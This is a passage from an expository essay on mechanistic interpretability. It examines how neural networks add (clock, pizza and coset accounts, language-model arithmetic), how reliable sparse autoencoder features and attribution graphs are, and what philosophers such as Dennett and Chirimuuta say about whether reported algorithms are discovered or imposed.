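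With 113 numbers on the circle, one step is 3.2 degrees, and the best wrong answers score 0.998. The network needs several frequencies to separate them from the right one, and it used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

### Evidence from the weights and from training

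Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They applied a Fourier transform to the weights that read in the numbers and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength. Later parts of the network used five of these. A sum of five cosine scores, one for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's own scores. For 433 of the 512 units in the layer after the attention heads, a simple formula in a single frequency explained at least 85% of the unit's variance.

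They then removed each of the five frequencies from the network's output in turn, and its predictions became clearly worse each time. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the error by 70%. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the error by 3% and left every answer unchanged.

The network's training history gave further evidence. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but a version of its output restricted to the five frequencies began to improve. The network started to answer unseen pairs correctly only after that, while the penalty on large weights removed what it had memorised. The method was therefore forming well before the network's answers improved. However, the researchers had identified the five frequencies from the finished network, so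 they were tracing a known mechanism back through training and could not have predicted which frequencies the network would end up using.

This looks much more like discovery than the alignments that flexible maps can produce. Nobody had proposed the method for this network, so the researchers weren't looking for a match to an algorithm they already favoured. Their formula also uses only five adjustable coefficients to describe the scores for about 1.4 million combinations of two inputs and a possible answer, and five coefficients are too few to contain the method's steps.

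What researchers found still depended on their choice of tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of networks doing such multiplication had used the Fourier transform suited to addition and found every frequency present, which suggested a messier method. A transform suited to multiplication shows only a few frequencies, because the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁸. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3², which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. Finding only a few frequencies still tells us something about the network, because applying a transform doesn't guarantee a simple result, as the additive one shows.

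### The clock and the pizza

Most of this evidence concerns the frequencies at the start and the scores at the end. Different steps in between might produce nearly the same scores. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported this for addition modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the method described above the clock and found a different method, the pizza, in transformers whose attention heads gave every position the same weight.

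Both methods put the numbers on a circle. The clock multiplies coordinates to get the summed angle, while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, one full turn past the position of 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives the position of 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

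A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Units that replace negative sums with zero can easily produce absolute values, since one unit can pass on x and another −x. The pizza algorithm works less well for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are narrow. Its scores are the clock algorithm's multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre.

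| Sum modulo 7 | Method | Score of the right answer, 2 | Score of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | Clock | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | Pizza | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 6 + 3 | Clock | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | Pizza | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence on the distance between the inputs. When they kept only one frequency in a network with uniform attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. Since a formula for the wrong method explained three quarters of the variance, a figure of that size is weak evidence for any reported algorithm unless someone has also measured how well rival formulas fit.

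They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the representation of each input. Changes to either input have the same effect under the pizza, which is generally not true under the clock. The similarity between the two inputs' effects was 99% in the network with uniform attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. The team then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that looked like pizzas and those that looked like clocks. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become clocks.

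Many networks fitted neither description. By the team's strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task arranged numbers in circles, as did about 6 to 12% of deeper ones. Some networks placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Both can be true if researchers mostly study, or mostly write up, the networks that form circles.

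### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

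A unit tuned to one frequency can supply this kind of information. Modulo 66, a unit with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. But 67 is prime, so modulo 67 the same frequency doesn't pick out an exact group, and the unit responds strongly to some numbers and progressively less to others. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate such a unit an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies, each of which favours a different set of answers, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. For example, frequency 35 resolves the near tie at frequency 14.

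They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. Networks trained modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact groups, which is consistent with the remainder theorem being a good description of what they do.

The team had expected networks to use the exact theorem. They found that a network often learned just one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that didn't, and that the two kinds of unit behaved alike. So they loosened the algorithm to cover both. This is a normal way to improve a hypothesis, but the looser algorithm rules out less. It doesn't specify how a unit comes to respond to an approximate coset, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

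### A disagreement about grain or about the network

Grain is the amount of detail that a description keeps. Two accounts of a network differ only in grain if the finer one implies the coarser one. They disagree about the network if they predict different results for some measurement.

By this test, the abstract algorithm doesn't contradict the claim that clocks and pizzas are different. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard procedure for searching a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. Anyone who counts those programs as one algorithm will count the clock and the pizza as one too. But Marr's algorithmic level includes the steps a system uses, and multiplying coordinates is a different step from finding a midpoint, so at that level of detail there are two algorithms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses another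 level of detail, treating sines and cosines as a way to implement rotations and composing the rotations as the algorithm. That description fits the clock, but it fits the pizza awkwardly because a midpoint isn't a composition of two rotations.

Researchers also disagree about whether trained networks use the clock algorithm at all, and describing the algorithms in more or less detail would not remove that disagreement. In a clock network, the inputs to the layer after attention should form a ring, because the attention heads have already produced the summed angle, whereas in a pizza network they should fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, checked this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. They grouped the units by frequency and plotted all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Both networks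 gave a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in each. The two kinds were also nearly indistinguishable in a larger statistical comparison of trained networks. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

This result changes the account of the middle of the calculation but leaves the five frequencies and the cosine scores unchanged. Nanda and colleagues found the summed angle in the activations of the 512 units, after the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked just before that rule. They can both be right if the summed angle first appears when the rule is applied, but the later result contradicts the claim that the attention heads had already computed it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked modulo 59, so extending their result to the original network, which worked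 modulo 113, is an inference, although a reasonable one.

The difference in sensitivity that Zhong and colleagues measured, 99% against 33%, is also real. Two networks that both form discs can still differ in how attention responds to its inputs, so "the same algorithm" may again mean the same at one level of detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also choose a level of detail when they classify networks. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its units formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. The researchers count the torus and the disc as one class because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, but someone interested in how many dimensions a network uses would count them as two.

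### Networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is an example of what mathematicians call group multiplication. Another example is combining two shuffles of five objects, where the answer is the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 shuffles and therefore 14,400 pairs, and the order usually changes the answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve these tasks by multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). Each shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is highest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations and the score becomes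 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric method is a special case. In one network, scores based on two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance. Networks trained from different starting values used different families, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that only the general method is universal.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experimental setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies tables, except in the trivial case where each table is a single number. Nearly every unit sorted the shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that put a particular object in a particular place. Together, such units can determine where every object ends up.

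The simplest units track whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. One such unit receives 1 for an even first shuffle and −1 for an odd one, and the reverse for the second shuffle. The total is 0 when both are even or both odd, 2 when only the first is even, and −2 when only the second is. The unit replaces negative totals with zero, so it also outputs 0 in the last case, and the network needs other units to detect that case. Stander and colleagues predicted that the network would do better if its units took absolute values instead, and it did. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Changing the sign of the signals from both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, while changing only one reduced it to zero, which also fits the idea that the signals should cancel when the shuffles match.

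Stander and colleagues also proved that a network that counts shared groups will produce scores that correlate with the matrix method's. The 84.8% is therefore compatible with both accounts. The disagreement is about the network, because the product of two matrices either can be recovered from the activations or can't. Chughtai and colleagues reported recovering it, and Stander and colleagues couldn't.

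Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified act on a small set of directions stored in the weights, and each shuffle swaps these directions with one another. For shuffles of four objects, for example, the directions can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. This explains how one team could find matrices and the other could find groups of shuffles in the same weights.

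Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a proof about the network's accuracy. Running the network on every pair of inputs can always prove how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out how far its score for the right answer exceeds its scores for the others.
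3. Work out the greatest possible difference between the scores of the real and idealised networks.
4. Count the pairs for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

If the explanation is false, the guarantee is weaker but still true, because the idealised network is then too far from the real one for the last step to count many pairs. The team used the new account to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five objects, about three times faster than running every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

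The method also puts some limits on how detailed an explanation should be. A description that is too coarse can't support a proof, and one as detailed as the weights saves no time. But more than half of the networks lacked a strong guarantee, either because they work differently or because the explanation is still incomplete. The earlier explanations may have been correct as far as they went but not detailed enough, and a cleverer proof might have derived a stronger guarantee from them. A good proof also doesn't rule out a second explanation that supports an equally good proof.

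### How language models add

Training a small network on one task creates little pressure for its weights to do anything else. Language models learn addition while learning to predict text, and researchers have reported several mechanisms by which they add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used interchange interventions to locate the important components in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, the resulting circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on problems the model could already solve, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer were enough in the middle and late layers.

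The team then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the score of 158 along with those of its neighbours, and other neurons that favoured different sets of numbers narrowed the answer to 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns of this kind. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

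The 96% figure measures the circuit's performance, which doesn't depend on how its neurons are described. The 91% figure is the share of neurons classified as matching a pattern, which required an overlap of more than 60% between the neuron's activity and the pattern. Neither figure measures how much of the model's behaviour the simple patterns would reproduce by themselves.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models add using trigonometry, representing numbers with waves whose periods suit decimal notation. In the same year, Anthropic reported that its model Claude adds along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and another finding its last digit. It based this on diagrams that trace how features influence one another. The two results together can identify the sum. For 36 + 59, if one path estimates that the sum lies between 88 and 97 and the other finds that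 it ends in 5, the sum must be 95.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Although it represents months in a circle, it doesn't move around the circle as the clock method would. The circle was recoverable where the model reads the month, but at the position where it produces the answer, no circle of months appeared until several layers after the addition.

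Swapping internal states supported this account. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. In such swaps from questions about months, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. The swaps worked even for questions that the model answers wrongly. When asked for the month twenty months after October, it often computed 30 but failed to convert it to the right month.

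Feucht and colleagues located the sum using distributed alignment search, so their result needs more support than a high IIA, especially in the model where slightly more flexible maps had produced a spurious carry. Further support comes from probes that they trained only on ordinary addition and then used to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. A map that had only memorised addition problems would not be expected to work on those questions. They had to make the changes ten times stronger than the natural signal, which may mean that other parts of the model also carry the sum.

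They also identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron's activity repeated as the sum increased, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to odd sums can be described as a heuristic or as a wave with period 2. Waves with periods 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, an even sum that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4. These waves would therefore give the same result as Claude's last-digit path. Waves with longer periods, or neurons that respond to a range of values, could supply the approximate size. But evidence about Llama doesn't show that Claude uses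 waves, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that their mechanism occurs in other models.

The accounts of the two Llama models conflict over how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated and treat waves as only part of a more complex mechanism. Feucht and colleagues report that neurons with the same period work together, so their contributions add up to an arrow pointing to the right answer on that period's circle. The effect of removing the two neurons with period 2 is consistent with both views. It shifts the model towards neighbouring answers, which we would expect whether the neurons formed part of a wave or were just two useful rules about odd and even numbers. Feucht and colleagues selected their 28 neurons from one layer for their effect on the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues classified 3,200 neurons for each operation,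 across sixteen layers. Researchers could sort the addition neurons in that larger set by period and see how many fall into the same families.

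## What the researcher contributes to the reported algorithm

Some of the disagreements about how networks add came from the researchers' choices, such as which transform to apply or where in the calculation to look. So for any reported algorithm, we can ask how much of it comes from the network and how much from the researchers.

A similar question arises with maps. Every reasonable map of the world shows Greenland as an island. A mapmaker can draw either a road map or a relief map of a valley, and both are accurate. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger.

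A reported algorithm can be a discovery, a selection or an imposition, and one report can contain all three. It is a discovery if any reasonable method would have given the same result. It is a selection if several descriptions are true of the network and the researcher has chosen one of them. It is an imposition if the structure it describes comes from the method.

To separate the network's contribution from their own, researchers can hold the network fixed and change one of their own choices at a time. Findings that stay the same may be discoveries about the network. If a finding changes, researchers still need to check whether both versions were accurate. They can also keep the method fixed and change the network, as in the earlier comparisons with untrained networks. Varying the method can miss an assumption that the different methods share. For example, if every atlas used the Mercator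 projection, comparing atlases wouldn't reveal that it exaggerates Greenland's size.

### The choices behind a circuit

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour and some inputs that display it. For example, they might study how a language model completes sentences about who gave something to whom, all written to one template. Another template may lead to a different circuit, and both circuits can be accurate, so choosing a template usually means selecting which of the model's circuits to describe. This becomes a problem when someone reports the circuit for one template as the model's general method.

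Researchers also decide how much of the behaviour a circuit has to reproduce before they stop adding connections to it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two versions of a model on the sentences about giving, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training meant to make it harder to mislead. The two circuits were the same size at a threshold of 85%, but at a stricter threshold the ordinary model needed a much larger one. Whether one model appears to have a simpler mechanism than the other therefore depends on the threshold.

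Researchers add claims when they label parts of the activations. The label "Texas" implies that the labeled part should respond to Houston as well as Dallas, but not to every large American city. If nobody has tested a label on new inputs, it may describe only the examples that suggested it.

Finally, researchers decide how much of the behaviour to leave unexplained, and treating the rest as noise is a claim about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

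The remaining choice is which units to describe, and researchers have studied its effects in most detail.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds units

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites the activations x as a weighted sum of a few entries:

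x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The strengths z are never negative, and for any one input most of them should be zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. People or language models then label each entry by examining texts in which it is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this method to show that researchers always bring some theory to their work. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, even though nobody specifies which features it should find.

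The penalty can also affect which entries appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. If blue is the direction (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). The smaller dictionary needs two entries to represent it, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. The larger one can use a single entry, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations, but the larger one has the lower penalty. If the network handles colour and shape separately, the penalty would be imposing the "blue square" entry on it.

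Two features can also be hard to tell apart because of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every blue thing in the data were square, no method that only reconstructs activations could reliably separate blue from square without further assumptions.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight sparse autoencoder dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 entries. Adding certain entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had been incomplete. They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary. It represented the entry for Einstein as a combination of more general ones, including entries for scientists, famous people and Germany.

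On average, about four general entries replaced each original entry, and they explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. Many entries are therefore partly composite, but the unexplained 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues examined only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

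### The same network with different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the dictionaries' random starting values differed. An algorithm then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, both in the pattern that activates it and in the direction it contributes to the reconstruction.

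Only 42% of the entries were shared, and 30% in larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of entries appeared in just one. Many of these had clear labels, so a researcher with a single dictionary would miss meaningful entries. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. The main experiments used a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. An older design, which penalises the sum of the strengths, gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a full list of the features the model uses.

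That conclusion is reasonable for the dictionary as a whole, but some entries are much more stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. Many entries appeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% figure, because the model was different and the team compared only the directions that entries contribute.

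Removing the stable entries also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones did. The team removed four times as many unstable entries to make the comparison fair, because those were active less often. Unstable entries tended to respond to superficial details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Barez and colleagues likewise report that frequent entries with clear meanings tend to reappear when the starting values change, and they recommend publishing a dictionary's stability alongside its reconstruction error.

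Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries had different directions from one dictionary to the next, but together covered much the same region of the activations. The team then built artificial data from known features confined to such a region, and the dictionaries recovered the region but not the features. So when two dictionaries disagree, the network may still have definite features that the method can't identify.

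Too little data causes some of the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With five million tokens, only 2% of the entries had a close match in the reference, and with fifty million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at five million, so it is a poor indicator of whether the entries are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will agree in the long run, but the proof assumes that training succeeds and that only one set of features is best, and the second assumption is the one in dispute.

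### Plausible entries in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train dictionaries on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each sampled entry. It then read texts with some words highlighted and used the label to judge whether the entry was active on those words.

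In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced each word's usual code with random noise in the trained models, the scores were near chance. The likely reason is that text has a sparse structure, since any one word appears only occasionally, and a random network preserves some of that structure. The labels may therefore correctly describe something that comes from the text and not from training.

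In trained networks, though, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words than entries in random networks, which usually responded to one word or a few. This suggests that the trained networks had more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is no evidence that a dictionary has captured what a trained network learned, not that dictionaries fail to capture it.

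Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary partly random. In some versions, they set either the entries' directions or the patterns that activate the entries to random values and kept them fixed. In another, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of changing the model's answers, against 0.72. All of the restricted dictionaries still learned something, and 37 degrees leaves a direction plenty of room to change in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, the ordinary dictionaries should have had a larger advantage if the particular directions mattered as much as researchers usually assume.

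The team also tested dictionaries on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%, while another recovered only three features. Although the known features certainly existed in this case, most designs produced others instead.

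### Attribution graphs

To describe an algorithm, researchers need to know both its units and how those units affect one another. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a method for drawing these effects as a diagram called an attribution graph.

1. Researchers train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a layer will output from what it receives. In the cross-layer version, one entry can contribute to several later layers.
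2. They substitute the transcoder for the model's simple layers, the ones that lie between the layers of attention heads. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, they fix the attention heads' patterns at the values they had in the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, and draw these effects as arrows.
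5. They remove the parts that contribute little to the answer, group similar features and label the groups.

Step 3 makes the effects simple sums. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of an arrow as the first feature's activation multiplied by its weight on the second. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6.

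The error terms are necessary because the replacement is imperfect. Anthropic's largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms makes the two agree exactly on the prompt under study, but this agreement isn't evidence for the graph, because the researchers added whatever was missing. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, draws the error terms as nodes beside the features. An error node with strong arrows shows an influence that the graph doesn't explain. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

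Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

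The replacement model might reach the right answer by steps that the original model doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". The original model's attention heads and layers produced this answer, so the effect wasn't just a property of the transcoder. The swap is good evidence that something in Claude's activations at that point represents the U.S. state and affects the answer. It doesn't test the parts that the researchers removed, or whether the features they grouped as "Texas" belong together.

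*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a more detailed check on an image generator. The researchers switched off one feature at a time in the unmodified model, measured how the other features changed, and compared the changes with the graph's predictions. This tested the intermediate steps as well as the output. Agreement was similar to what Anthropic found in a related test on a language model. However, the 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so the result may not hold for graphs that nobody had picked out as interesting.

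Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself. Replication by people who use the same kind of transcoder helps rule out mistakes, but it can't reveal an assumption they all share. Grouping features also usually depends on human judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate this, which would at least let researchers vary the grouping systematically.

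### Ayonrinde and Jaburi on explanations inside networks

To decide whether Claude really has a Texas step, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would start from their Explanatory View Hypothesis, the view that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The ideal version of such an explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, accounts for the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the activations at each layer as well as the final answers.

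Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their argument from the philosophy of science. For example, satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be a miracle if relativity were wildly wrong. They apply this reasoning twice.

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. This would be a miracle unless their internal structures roughly matched regularities in the world, so there is an explanation inside them to find.
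3. Suppose a researcher's account correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of interventions.
4. This would be a miracle too, unless the account roughly matched the explanation in the network.

They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. Two networks, or two descriptions of one network, can capture the same regularity in different ways, and the fourth step supports every account that predicts equally well. The exclusive-or networks had many such accounts. The results with partly random dictionaries also show that a method can score well on the usual tests while most of its features are wrong.

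Predicting every layer is a harder test, however, and can expose errors that checking only the answers would miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Nanda and colleagues' account of the network that adds modulo 113 as an example of a faithful explanation. Later work on similar networks cast doubt on one of the account's intermediate steps, a problem that nobody could have found by checking the network's sums.

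On this view, the Dallas circuit is a partial extraction. The swap to California supports the Texas step, but the account doesn't yet predict what the model does where it relies on error terms or fixed attention patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, so they can allow that researchers choose how much to report, as long as what they report was already in the model.

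### Dennett on real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a different condition in "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a row of a thousand dots alternates between black and white, except for ten dots of the wrong colour. The rule plus ten exceptions is much shorter than a list of a thousand colours, so the pattern is real, and it would be real even if nobody had noticed it. Someone who knows the rule can also predict the colours of dots they haven't seen.

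Dennett accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few, and both may predict well. He saw no need for a further fact about which pattern is the true one. On this view, it is ordinary for a researcher to select one pattern among several, but a researcher can still impose an algorithm on a network. The alignment maps that make any network fit any algorithm do this, because they have to store the answer to each swap and so are no shorter than a list of those answers.

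To apply this to the Texas step, suppose a model knows ten cities in each of fifty states. If it only names the capital of each city's state, a list of its answers has 500 entries. A description with a state step needs 500 city-state pairs and 50 state-capital pairs, so it is longer. But if the model also answers four other questions about each state, such as who its governor is, the list grows to 2,500 entries and the description with a state step to only 750. The Texas step is a real pattern in the model's behaviour if it helps predict answers to many questions, and a graph for one prompt can't establish that it does.

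But a model that had memorised all 2,500 answers separately would show the same pattern. To support a claim about the algorithm, the pattern must also let us describe the activations and the effects of interventions more briefly. A single rule that predicted the result of swapping any state for any other would do this.

### Chirimuuta on simplification

Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) gives scientists a larger part in producing what they describe. Brains are too complicated to understand fully, so neuroscientists simplify them, in experiments as well as in theories. They hold most conditions constant, average over many trials and borrow ideas from machines such as computers. In Chirimuuta's view, the brain and these methods together produce the orderly level that neuroscientists describe. Chirimuuta compares this knowledge to touch, because what we learn by handling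 an object depends on both the object and how we handle it.

The history of the reflex gives this view its best support. In the early twentieth century, many physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of simple reflexes. They could produce clean reflexes in the laboratory, often in animals whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain. Charles Sherrington, who led much of this work, regarded the simple reflex as a convenient fiction, because all the parts of an intact nervous system affect one another. Scientists later gave up the reflex as a general theory of behaviour. Its success under simplified conditions hadn't shown that the behaviour of intact animals was made up of simple reflexes. This history directly challenges arguments from miracles.

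Anthropic's researchers simplified Claude in comparable ways. They fixed the attention patterns, removed weak connections, grouped several features under the label "Texas" and presented one of the prompts that produced a readable graph. Chirimuuta's view suggests that the two-step circuit describes this simplified model and should not be read as a description of the unmodified one.

But researchers can undo their simplifications far more easily in a network than in an animal. Sherrington couldn't reconnect a spinal cord to see whether a reflex still worked as predicted, whereas Anthropic's researchers could return to the original model and replace Texas with California. The worry is stronger for the prompts they left out, because if the state step predicts Claude's behaviour only on prompts that give readable graphs, much of the order comes from the choice of prompts.

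Changing the units would be a more direct test. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through individual neurons instead of learned features, and includes a set of questions about capitals. Researchers could draw both kinds of graph for one model, use several dictionaries with different starting values, and choose the prompts at random. A state step that appeared every time and correctly predicted the results of swaps would be hard to attribute to any of their choices, but if it appeared with only one dictionary, they would have good reason to suspect that the dictionary had produced it.
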